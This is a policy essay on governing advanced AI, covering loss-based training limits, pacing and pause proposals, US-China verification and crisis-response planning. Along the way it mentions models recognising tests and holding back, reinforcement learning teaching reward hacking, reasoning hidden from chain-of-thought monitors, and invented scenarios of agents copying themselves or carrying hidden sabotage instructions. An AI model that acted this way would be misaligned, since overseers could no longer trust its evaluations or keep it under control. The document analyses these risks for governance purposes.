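**Estimated risk** would be the ideal trigger if anyone could measure it, because it accounts for a model's users and safeguards as well as its abilities. American nuclear regulators aim for no more than one severe core accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and engineers can check a design against this using decades of records on pumps and valves. No such records exist for AI. If a law allowed a 1% chance of extinction, development could continue under the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament (0.38%) but would have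 to stop under the median AI expert's (3%). Risk estimates are more useful earlier, for deciding where to set a capability threshold.

**Pretraining loss** has attracted the most attention recently. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. At 80%, the loss would be 0.22. Researchers also call it log-perplexity.

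Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so loss could serve as a shared measure of models' abilities. Ordinary tests are less suitable because they become too easy and can't be written for abilities nobody has foreseen. Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a definite milestone. One possible milestone is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down for bad intentions.

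A limit would have to be set quickly. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and an internal model had reached 0.732 in November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The remaining drop of 0.032 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the newer rate, compared with about 17 months at the older one.

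Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The table shows four OpenAI models, with ability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
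|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the considerably more capable o3. The problem extends beyond four models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously.

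A company can also easily make its model's loss worse on purpose, and it gives up nothing by doing so, because customers pay for what the finished model can do. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but probably not every subtler one.

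Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach models to seek rewards by improper means. In Anthropic's automated checks, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for its largest, Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin, since it covers only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested. Stronger pretraining also has its own danger. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so monitors have less to read.

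Companies also cannot simply compare their figures, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a long word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2. The loss per token is 1.2 for a model that treats the word as one token, but 0.4 for a model that splits it into three. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could solve this fairly easily with a shared set of test texts.

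They support a loss limit despite its faults, as a first standard that others could improve. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research AI is doing. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks that last measure deserves at least as much attention as a model's scores. A government could similarly use compute and loss to decide which models to examine closely, and capability tests to decide what safeguards they need.

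### How triggers fail

Companies' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. The paper warns that disagreement over where a threshold lies can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in a 2014 experiment about climate tipping points. Players in groups of ten decided how many chips to put into a common pool. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each, and each player received 5 cents for every chip in the pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay within a range, which was 145 to 155 at its narrowest and 100 to 200 at its widest. Groups often collected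 enough when the range was narrow but almost always fell short when it was wide.

The payoffs explain why. In the widest range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it. Adding the 5-cent return, the player gets back 20 cents from an expensive chip that costs €1. The group as a whole gets €2 from it, so everyone is worse off when they all keep their chips. In the narrowest range, the same chip lowers the chance of disaster by about ten points, which is worth €1.50 to its owner alone, so giving it makes sense even for a selfish player.

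AI companies are like the players with the wide range, since nobody knows at what level of ability a catastrophe becomes possible. Agreeing on a trigger does not remove that uncertainty, but it creates a line that a government can enforce. A voluntary trigger carries no fine. In the experiment, a fine of just over 80 cents for each expensive chip a player withheld would have made the chip worth giving even in the widest range.

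Anthropic's policy shows how competition can weaken a voluntary promise. The first version, in September 2023, committed the company to pause when its safeguards were not good enough. Under version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic would delay if it believed it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It reasoned that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. This is plausible, but it makes the promise weakest when competition is closest. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July.

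Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research had its first real test that autumn. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much as two years would have at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely.

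On 2 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it said it had met it, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than the behaviour of its existing models. METR thought July's models might already have met the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

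Counting expectations was sensible because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had not noticed one acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how large an acceleration it expected.

The measures that followed were mostly observation. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, carry out security research and publish its findings for outside review. The policy has separate, stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, it had no plans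 to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and was considering a policy change to preserve human control. The July version of the policy was still in force in early December.

On 30 November, Anthropic said it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, so *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) went too far in concluding from the October filing that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. But Anthropic chose both the delay and its length, and no trigger required either. In 2025, by contrast, several companies added safeguards against biological misuse when their tests could not rule out danger. Those safeguards were a much smaller sacrifice than losing a lead over competitors. Triggers may work best when the action they require is a small sacrifice, though a handful of cases is only weak evidence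 for this.

### Laws that can keep up

A legislature can give a trigger legal force, but a statute that specifies every detail soon goes out of date. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) recommends binding minimum standards that regulators revise as they learn. The EU's AI Act does have a way to update its compute threshold, contrary to what the paper says, but the paper is right that a single number gives developers an incentive to stay just below it.

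A legislature can keep standards current by setting the goal and giving an agency a deadline to write the technical standards. The agency may miss the deadline. In 1976 the US Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency 18 months to write the main rules on hazardous waste, and the agency took until 1980. In 1984 Congress passed a harsher law, which banned companies from burying each group of untreated hazardous waste from a fixed date unless the agency had set treatment standards for that group by then. Lawyers call this kind of default rule a hammer.

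The severity of the restriction that takes effect when an agency misses a deadline matters a great deal. For the early groups of waste, companies could continue disposing of them if they certified that no practical treatment was available, and the agency left many of those wastes without standards. The agency met the May 1990 deadline, when missing it would have triggered a full ban.

An AI law could use the same device. If an agency failed to set safeguards for a dangerous ability in time, developers could not deploy models that had it. Companies would have a strong reason to help the agency finish, whereas a default that let each company follow its own framework would give them a reason to delay.

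Review clauses address standards that have become outdated. Legislators usually schedule reviews by date, but for AI they could also require one whenever capabilities rise by an agreed amount. Some laws expire unless the legislature renews them, which protects people from obsolete rules but lets an industry escape regulation by delaying the renewal. For severe risks, it is safer to keep a standard in force until a new one replaces it, though emergency powers should expire.

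The strongest measure is the power to block a model. It lets regulators require a company to prove that its model is safe before use, as drug makers must with their drugs, or order the model shut down afterwards.

Members of Congress and others proposed several of these devices in autumn 2026. The table follows the summary by Kornbluh, who supports strong regulation.

| Proposal | Device | Main provision |
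|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Kelly | Delegated standards with a deadline | Agencies have six months to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each |
| Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs | Check before use | Testers chosen by the government examine models before release or broad internal use |
| Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Ability to stop a model | The largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models |
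| Experts advising California's governor | Power to block | Companies prove that they can shut a model down, and the state can order them to do so |
| Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | Fixed ban | No recursive self-improvement |
| Senator-elect Adam Hamilton | Permanent regulator | A new agency on the model of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

Kelly's plan comes closest to a set of if-then rules, because it ties safeguards to levels of danger. A six-month deadline is fast for a federal agency, but if AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow about 2.8-fold while officials were writing. As Kornbluh describes it, the plan has no default in case they are late. She recommends adding one, citing the hazardous waste law. Her reasons are partly legal. Duties written clearly into the statute are harder to evade now that the Supreme Court has told judges to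 stop deferring to agencies' readings of vague laws and has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies.

A ban on recursive self-improvement is hard to define. AI already writes much of the code at AI companies, so a complete ban would outlaw everyday practice, while a ban on full automation alone might take effect too late to matter. Amodei also wants legislation to include "speed limits" that prevent full recursive self-improvement. Both a ban and speed limits would need a measurable threshold between any AI involvement and full automation, and officials would have to keep moving it as the technology changed.

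### Objections

Opponents of early rules worry that such rules protect large companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. The state laws address this by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But as training becomes cheaper, a small company could build a dangerous model and escape those duties. A government could close the gap by applying capability thresholds to everyone and paying for small companies' tests. An if-then rule also costs most developers little until a model approaches the threshold, so it does less damage than a general licence requirement if the danger never appears.

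Officials could abuse a power to block models by punishing a company that criticised the government, or by approving a favoured company's model on weak evidence. The danger is greater where a president can dismiss the regulator. Published thresholds leave officials less discretion than a vague emergency power would. A law could also require written reasons and end any order after 30 days unless a court confirms it. These limits help only if courts can act quickly and get independent technical advice.

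Companies can also game the tests by training a model on similar questions or by making little effort to bring out its abilities. The model may also recognise a test and hold back. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train a copy of the model further to draw out anything it conceals. Regulators can use several measures at once and keep some tests secret. But secret tests make it harder for a company to challenge a decision it thinks is unfair, which increases the danger that regulators will use their power arbitrarily. An independent panel with access to the tests could hear appeals without publishing the questions.

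## Slowing development to gain time

A developer can reach a trigger before anyone has built the safeguards it calls for. The developer then has to hold back until the safeguards are ready, or a government has to make it do so. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to hold back in this way "capability restraint". In his view, safe development depends on this ability, on progress in safety research, and on knowing how large the risk is.

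In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The word became popular before people agreed on what it meant. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who signed the letter, says most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still "much faster than even today's" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Others who talk about pacing want research to stop. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that, because of this confusion, opponents attack policies nobody proposed and supporters promise benefits that their own policies would not bring.

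### Ways to slow down

Under a **waiting period**, a company that finishes training a model in March, for example, may sell it immediately but may not use it to help build more capable models until June. Until then, its researchers use an older model. In November Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for models with "significantly greater capabilities", and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Safety and security work can use the new model from the first day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

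The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that AI companies wait nine months before their own researchers use a new model. With a wait that long, the public would often use the model first, so outsiders could see how it behaved before it helped build its successor. The wait would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could tamper with the next one's training.

A **cap on research compute** limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, imagine a company that uses 64% of its computing power for this research and 19% to serve customers. A cap could cut the research share to 19%, with most of the freed computing power going to customers and raising their share to 51%. The company would log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities research or other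 work, have an independent auditor check the totals, and then publish them.

Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, because work that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too. Larsen and Dean would count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead suggests making companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company would then have little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety work, because its competitors would get the results too.

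**Delaying a training run** is a simpler way to gain time. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. An evaluator embedded in the company could probably tell, but outsiders can't.

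Anthropic took other steps that month that may matter more. According to Parekh, it is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens had already moved. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

**Release conditions tied to safety evidence** slow a company only when its model looks dangerous. Before proceeding, the company must get outside assessors to accept a safety case, an argument that the model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Amodei wants a law that would block training as well as release if a model's abilities had advanced faster than its safety and security.

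The AI Futures Project once considered a version with a numerical ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). Few parliaments would vote for such a ceiling, and American aviation rules allow only roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The group was well aware of the contrast with aviation, but it chose the figure because the risk at full speed was 75% in its example, and it doubted that the United States could get far below 40% while staying ahead of China.

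*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) rejects release conditions as the main way to slow development. Nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors would have to rely on judgement while the company pressed them to approve. Blocking a release also doesn't stop thieves from stealing the methods behind the model. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report support the first point. But a government that prefers waiting periods or caps will face the same ignorance when it has to decide whether to lift them.

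A **pause** stops work on more capable models for a limited time. The simplest version would require companies to use all their chips to serve customers. Auditors could check this without having to distinguish between types of research. Researchers could still think of better methods during the pause, and companies might stockpile training data before it starts.

A **prohibition** has no planned end date. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and most scientists agreed that it could be built safely.

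### How much time each method gains

On 1 December, the day after Amodei's second essay, the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of his measures. The figures in the first three rows of the table come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The figure for the cap is Larsen and Dean's estimate, and the last two rows come from the group's earlier work.

| Measure | Estimated gain |
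|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days before dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months before the first of these, and 3.5–5 months before the second |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year before progress becomes explosive |
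| Halt by American companies alone | About a year before China catches up |
| International agreement | Years, possibly decades |

The group's model simulates a loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. A 14-day wait means the AI doing the research is always two weeks older than it would otherwise be, so full automation arrives about two weeks late. Slower research then delays each later model a little more, and by the second milestone the delay has grown to four weeks.

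Postponing a training run barely slows this loop, because researchers keep improving their methods. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing power needed for a given ability falls by about a fifth in six weeks. A 13-week run postponed by six weeks would therefore take less than 11 weeks, and the company can use its chips for experiments while it waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even if the true delay were ten times as long, it would be less than five weeks.

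The estimate for the 60–90-day wait is optimistic because it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models. If a regulator counted a ten-point gain on some test as significant, a company could improve its models nine points at a time and never wait. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its wait.

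Nobody has observed AI research without people, so the model's most important inputs are guesses. The published figures are medians from a very wide range of results. The same group's forecasts of when AI research will be automated moved by more than a year between August and November, far more than the two months the waiting period would gain. The ranking of the measures is easier to trust than the numbers because it follows from how the loop works. If AI helps research much less than the group expects, a waiting period will delay progress less, but there will also be less need for one.

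Two months is too short for much lawmaking, since even Senator Kelly's fast timetable gives agencies six months to write their standards. A waiting period is more useful as a regular opportunity to examine each model before it starts work on its successor. Two weeks may be enough to run a standard set of tests, but it leaves little time to investigate any strange results.

### What people want the time for

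Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. Now they can study why models deceive, cheat and hack. He believes that with an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His September plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. He considered it urgent because he worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

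The November plan adds draft principles for a law, but Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely.

Amodei wants a year or two, but his waiting period would probably gain only two months. An agency could gain more time by lengthening the wait, and blocking unsafe models might add more, but he has not said how much time he expects from either. When he calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", he is referring to competition among American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well be substantial in that sense, but a delay can set one company back a great deal without changing when advanced AI arrives.

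The AI Futures Project wants much more time because it thinks alignment is much harder. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough. This disagreement matters more than the choice between a waiting period and a cap, and there is very little evidence on it. A slowdown within the United States might be enough if alignment needs one more year, but only an international agreement could provide ten.

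Lifland proposes that the United States pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, then use the time to negotiate with China. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind, while the government tried to slow China down. Pausing first would be more convincing than promising to pause, because it requires a sacrifice. But it would also give China part of what it wanted before it signed anything, so China would have a reason to sign only if it believed that American companies could and would restart. Those companies would need to keep their chips and staff ready throughout the talks.

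People who call for prohibition want time for science and public consent. They don't say how long that should take, which is consistent with a ban meant to end when the evidence is good enough. But experts are so divided that a broad scientific consensus may not arrive even if the danger is small, so a ban that depends on it could become permanent without anyone choosing that.

The US administration does not want the time at all. On 29 September President Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The same day he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

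1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix what it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

None of the layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as companies accepting responsibility. The accord could still help with a slowdown because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Amodei has said that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult without government support, and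 competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

According to Parekh, Washington dismissed Amodei's September plan as a hoax. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed it within hours, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, did not.

### An agreement with China

Some American security specialists also think a race would end badly. Beall (2025) told a committee of the House of Representatives that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted the United States to outcompete China commercially and militarily but be open to a narrow deal on superintelligence if each side could verify what the other was doing.

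The most detailed draft of such a deal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one-hundredth of the threshold in the California and New York laws, and monitor those above 10²². People could keep using existing AI systems.

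A limit on training alone would go out of date like any other compute threshold. If efficiency keeps improving at the recent rate, in about two and a half years a training run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what one of 10²⁶ achieves now. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. That ban is much harder to enforce, because researchers can work out an algorithm on a whiteboard, and a government would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to detect such work.

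**Verification would start with the chips.** Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. One small hidden cluster would not matter much, because 16 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 1,000 H100s would take only a month.

A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start counting there. They would compare production records with sales and with the chips found in data centres. The count would have to be very accurate, because if a country had 10 million H100s and inspectors lost track of 1% of them, the missing 100,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

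Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. During training, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering customers' questions needs much less communication between machines. Inspectors could therefore tell the two apart by measuring the traffic with devices called network taps. The AI Futures Project also suggests modifying data centres so that they can serve existing models but not train new ones. Governments would have to develop this equipment before signing an agreement. Otherwise, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips at first.

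**The weakest part of the draft agreement is its response to a breach.** Countries could start by demanding an explanation and an inspection, then impose sanctions. The draft also allows them to disable an illegal project, with force as a last resort. These measures might deter a small country, but neither the United States nor China could attack the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war. Each would depend mostly on the other's belief that cheating would restart a race neither wants. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

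The United States and China have a much more modest arrangement. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit AI development, but it could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. They did not limit their missiles until 1972. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. This would keep a treaty possible without requiring one now.

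China officially favours international rules but has not proposed a halt to AI development. It has issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization and published a safety framework that covers loss of control. The strongest warning came in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but Qiushi's editors would be unlikely to print a view that the leadership rejected.

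The United States and China also disagree about who should write the rules and who may buy the chips. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, proposes a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. Researchers from Chinese state bodies and companies contributed to the report, but it is not a government statement. Amodei wants both coordination with China and the export controls that Chinese experts object to. These aims are more compatible than they seem, because the United States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections. It would have less to offer if it had already given the controls up.

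The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a different criticism of Amodei's plan, arguing that risks on this scale concern countries outside any democratic coalition. It proposes that the UN General Assembly begin work on verification before the next big advance, and that the states most exposed to biological and cyber attack have a central role in setting testing standards. Poorer countries with weak defences have good reason to want a say. But nearly all the relevant chips and companies are in a few countries, so a deal between the two largest could start sooner and admit others later.

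### Objections to slowing down

**Rivals could catch up.** Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and the AI Futures Project puts it at about 4 to 8 months. But the group expects China to need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers progress partly by learning from American models and methods. If the lead were eight months, a six-month American pause would cut it to two months if Chinese progress continued at full speed, or to five months if it slowed to half speed.

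Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead, and that their advantage in computing power depends partly on export controls. Amodei supports three bills in Congress to tighten those controls, which would let American companies slow down while losing less of their lead. Supporters of a slowdown also argue that speed is worth less when security is poor, since China could steal a powerful model soon after an American company builds it. A few months spent on security might therefore lengthen the lead. These are good arguments that the United States could delay for a few months and keep its lead. Nobody has shown that it could stop alone for several years and still be ahead, and the AI Futures Project does not claim that it could.

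**Research could move out of sight.** A company that cannot release a model may continue to improve it internally, where the public learns less about what it can do. Westover gives this as a reason to avoid relying on release conditions. A long waiting period before internal use would instead let the company sell its new model immediately but delay using it for its own research. Auditors with full access to a company's chips could find most violations by a large developer. They could not inspect a secret state project, or a start-up abroad that had hired the researchers, so a strict domestic rule works best if other countries have similar ones.

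A slowdown would delay better models and any cures they might help to find, but existing models would still be available. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers would get almost three times as much computing power as before, which could lower prices and increase the use of AI in medicine and science.

A more serious worry is that progress might never restart. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI now advances mainly because investment keeps growing, and that a pause would frighten investors away. A technology can disappear for decades when it costs too much, as supersonic passenger flight has since Concorde stopped in 2003. Katja Grace (2026) considers this unlikely for AI in *Live disagreements with people around me*, because people will still want it if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She is probably right about a pause of months,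 since more than a billion people already use AI and companies earn large sums from it. A 20-year ban would be much riskier, because the specialised factories and skills might not survive it.

**Progress could jump when the slowdown ends.** Leicht thinks it could be a blunder to halt AI development and then resume in a worse position. Suppose companies stop training for a year, while the number of chips doubles and research makes training six times as efficient. The first run after the pause could have 12 times as much effective computing power as the last run before it, and nobody would have seen any models in between. If research into better methods also stopped, effective computing power would only double.

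The AI Futures Project accepts that unused chips are dangerous and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to prevent a rush if an international agreement collapses. Within one country, milder measures could limit the jump. Companies could use their spare chips to serve customers, though they would still have the chips when the limit ended. A government could also lift the limit in stages. It could raise the cap on research compute from 15% to 20%, test the resulting models, and allow the next increase only when it understood how they behaved.

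## Preparing to respond to a crisis

Prevention may fail however much time a slowdown gains, so governments also need to plan how they would respond. Most rank risks by likelihood and impact, then plan for those at the top. Britain's ranking, the National Security Risk Assessment, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

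Advanced AI fits this system badly. Experts disagree about whether dangerous AI is two years away or twenty, so officials can exclude it without making an obvious mistake. The risk may still be likely enough to include. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the British minimum. But an official who distrusts such forecasts has no better estimate to use in the ranking. Britain's public register treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure on society, which gives departments little reason to plan for a sudden emergency.

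Ranking risks can mislead even when the right kind of disaster comes first. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and officials prepared for one, but not for a disease that could spread through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. Large-scale testing and contact tracing would have helped against many infectious diseases, but Britain had to build both after the pandemic began.

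### Planning around capabilities

Capability-based planning means working out what a government must be able to do in a wide range of emergencies, without first judging which is most likely. Defence planners have used it for decades. Isaak Mengesha and four colleagues adapt it to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, using the ideas behind robust decision making.

Planners start by collecting scenarios that differ as much as possible. The paper covers loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack, and divides each class along three axes with two options each. The axes for loss of control are whether a few actors or many have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place. Three axes give eight combinations, and planners look for a scenario to fit each. Without such a rule, they tend to collect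 whatever worries them at the time. Of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list toward it. Stating the axes makes this kind of bias easier to see, but a different team would still choose different axes.

Next, planners list response capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" and "deployed model". For each scenario, they answer three yes-or-no questions about every capability: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score, from 1 to 3, how much the capability would help and how much its use would harm others. They must imagine using it at a specific moment, when officials would know enough to act and could still reach the target.

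The table rates one capability, cutting off a deployed model, in three invented scenarios.

| Scenario | Needed? | Can be improvised? | Response fails without it? | Effectiveness | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's agents copy themselves onto customers' computers but still depend on the company's servers | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| A hostile state has hidden sabotage instructions in a model that runs much of the power grid | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 3 |
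| Terrorists have used a chatbot's advice to make a pathogen, and people are already ill | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 2 |

Cutting off the model stops the runaway agents but disrupts the company's customers for some weeks. It also stops the sabotage of the grid but blacks out whole cities. In the third scenario, it prevents other people from getting the same advice but does not help the patients.

A decision rule turns these ratings into priorities. Under a no-regret rule, a capability passes if it is needed and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. Cutting off the model passes only in the first scenario. Under a rule that selects capabilities with no substitute, it passes in the first two. If the grid's operators could run it by hand, the side effects in the second scenario might fall from 3 to 2, and the cut-off would then pass the no-regret rule in two of the three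 scenarios. Officials will hesitate to use an off switch that blacks out cities, so manual controls make it much more usable.

In their small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of their 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. Rating all 65 against the 28 scenarios would require 9,100 judgements from each rater, across 1,820 pairs. The researchers describe the pilot's numbers as illustrative and do not defend the exact ranking.

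Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every decision rule. If a larger study confirms this, a government could start on coordination before settling how cautious it wants to be. The exception was a rule that counts only actions able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Coordination is cheap and widely useful, but a government that prepared nothing else could face a model that nobody could switch off.

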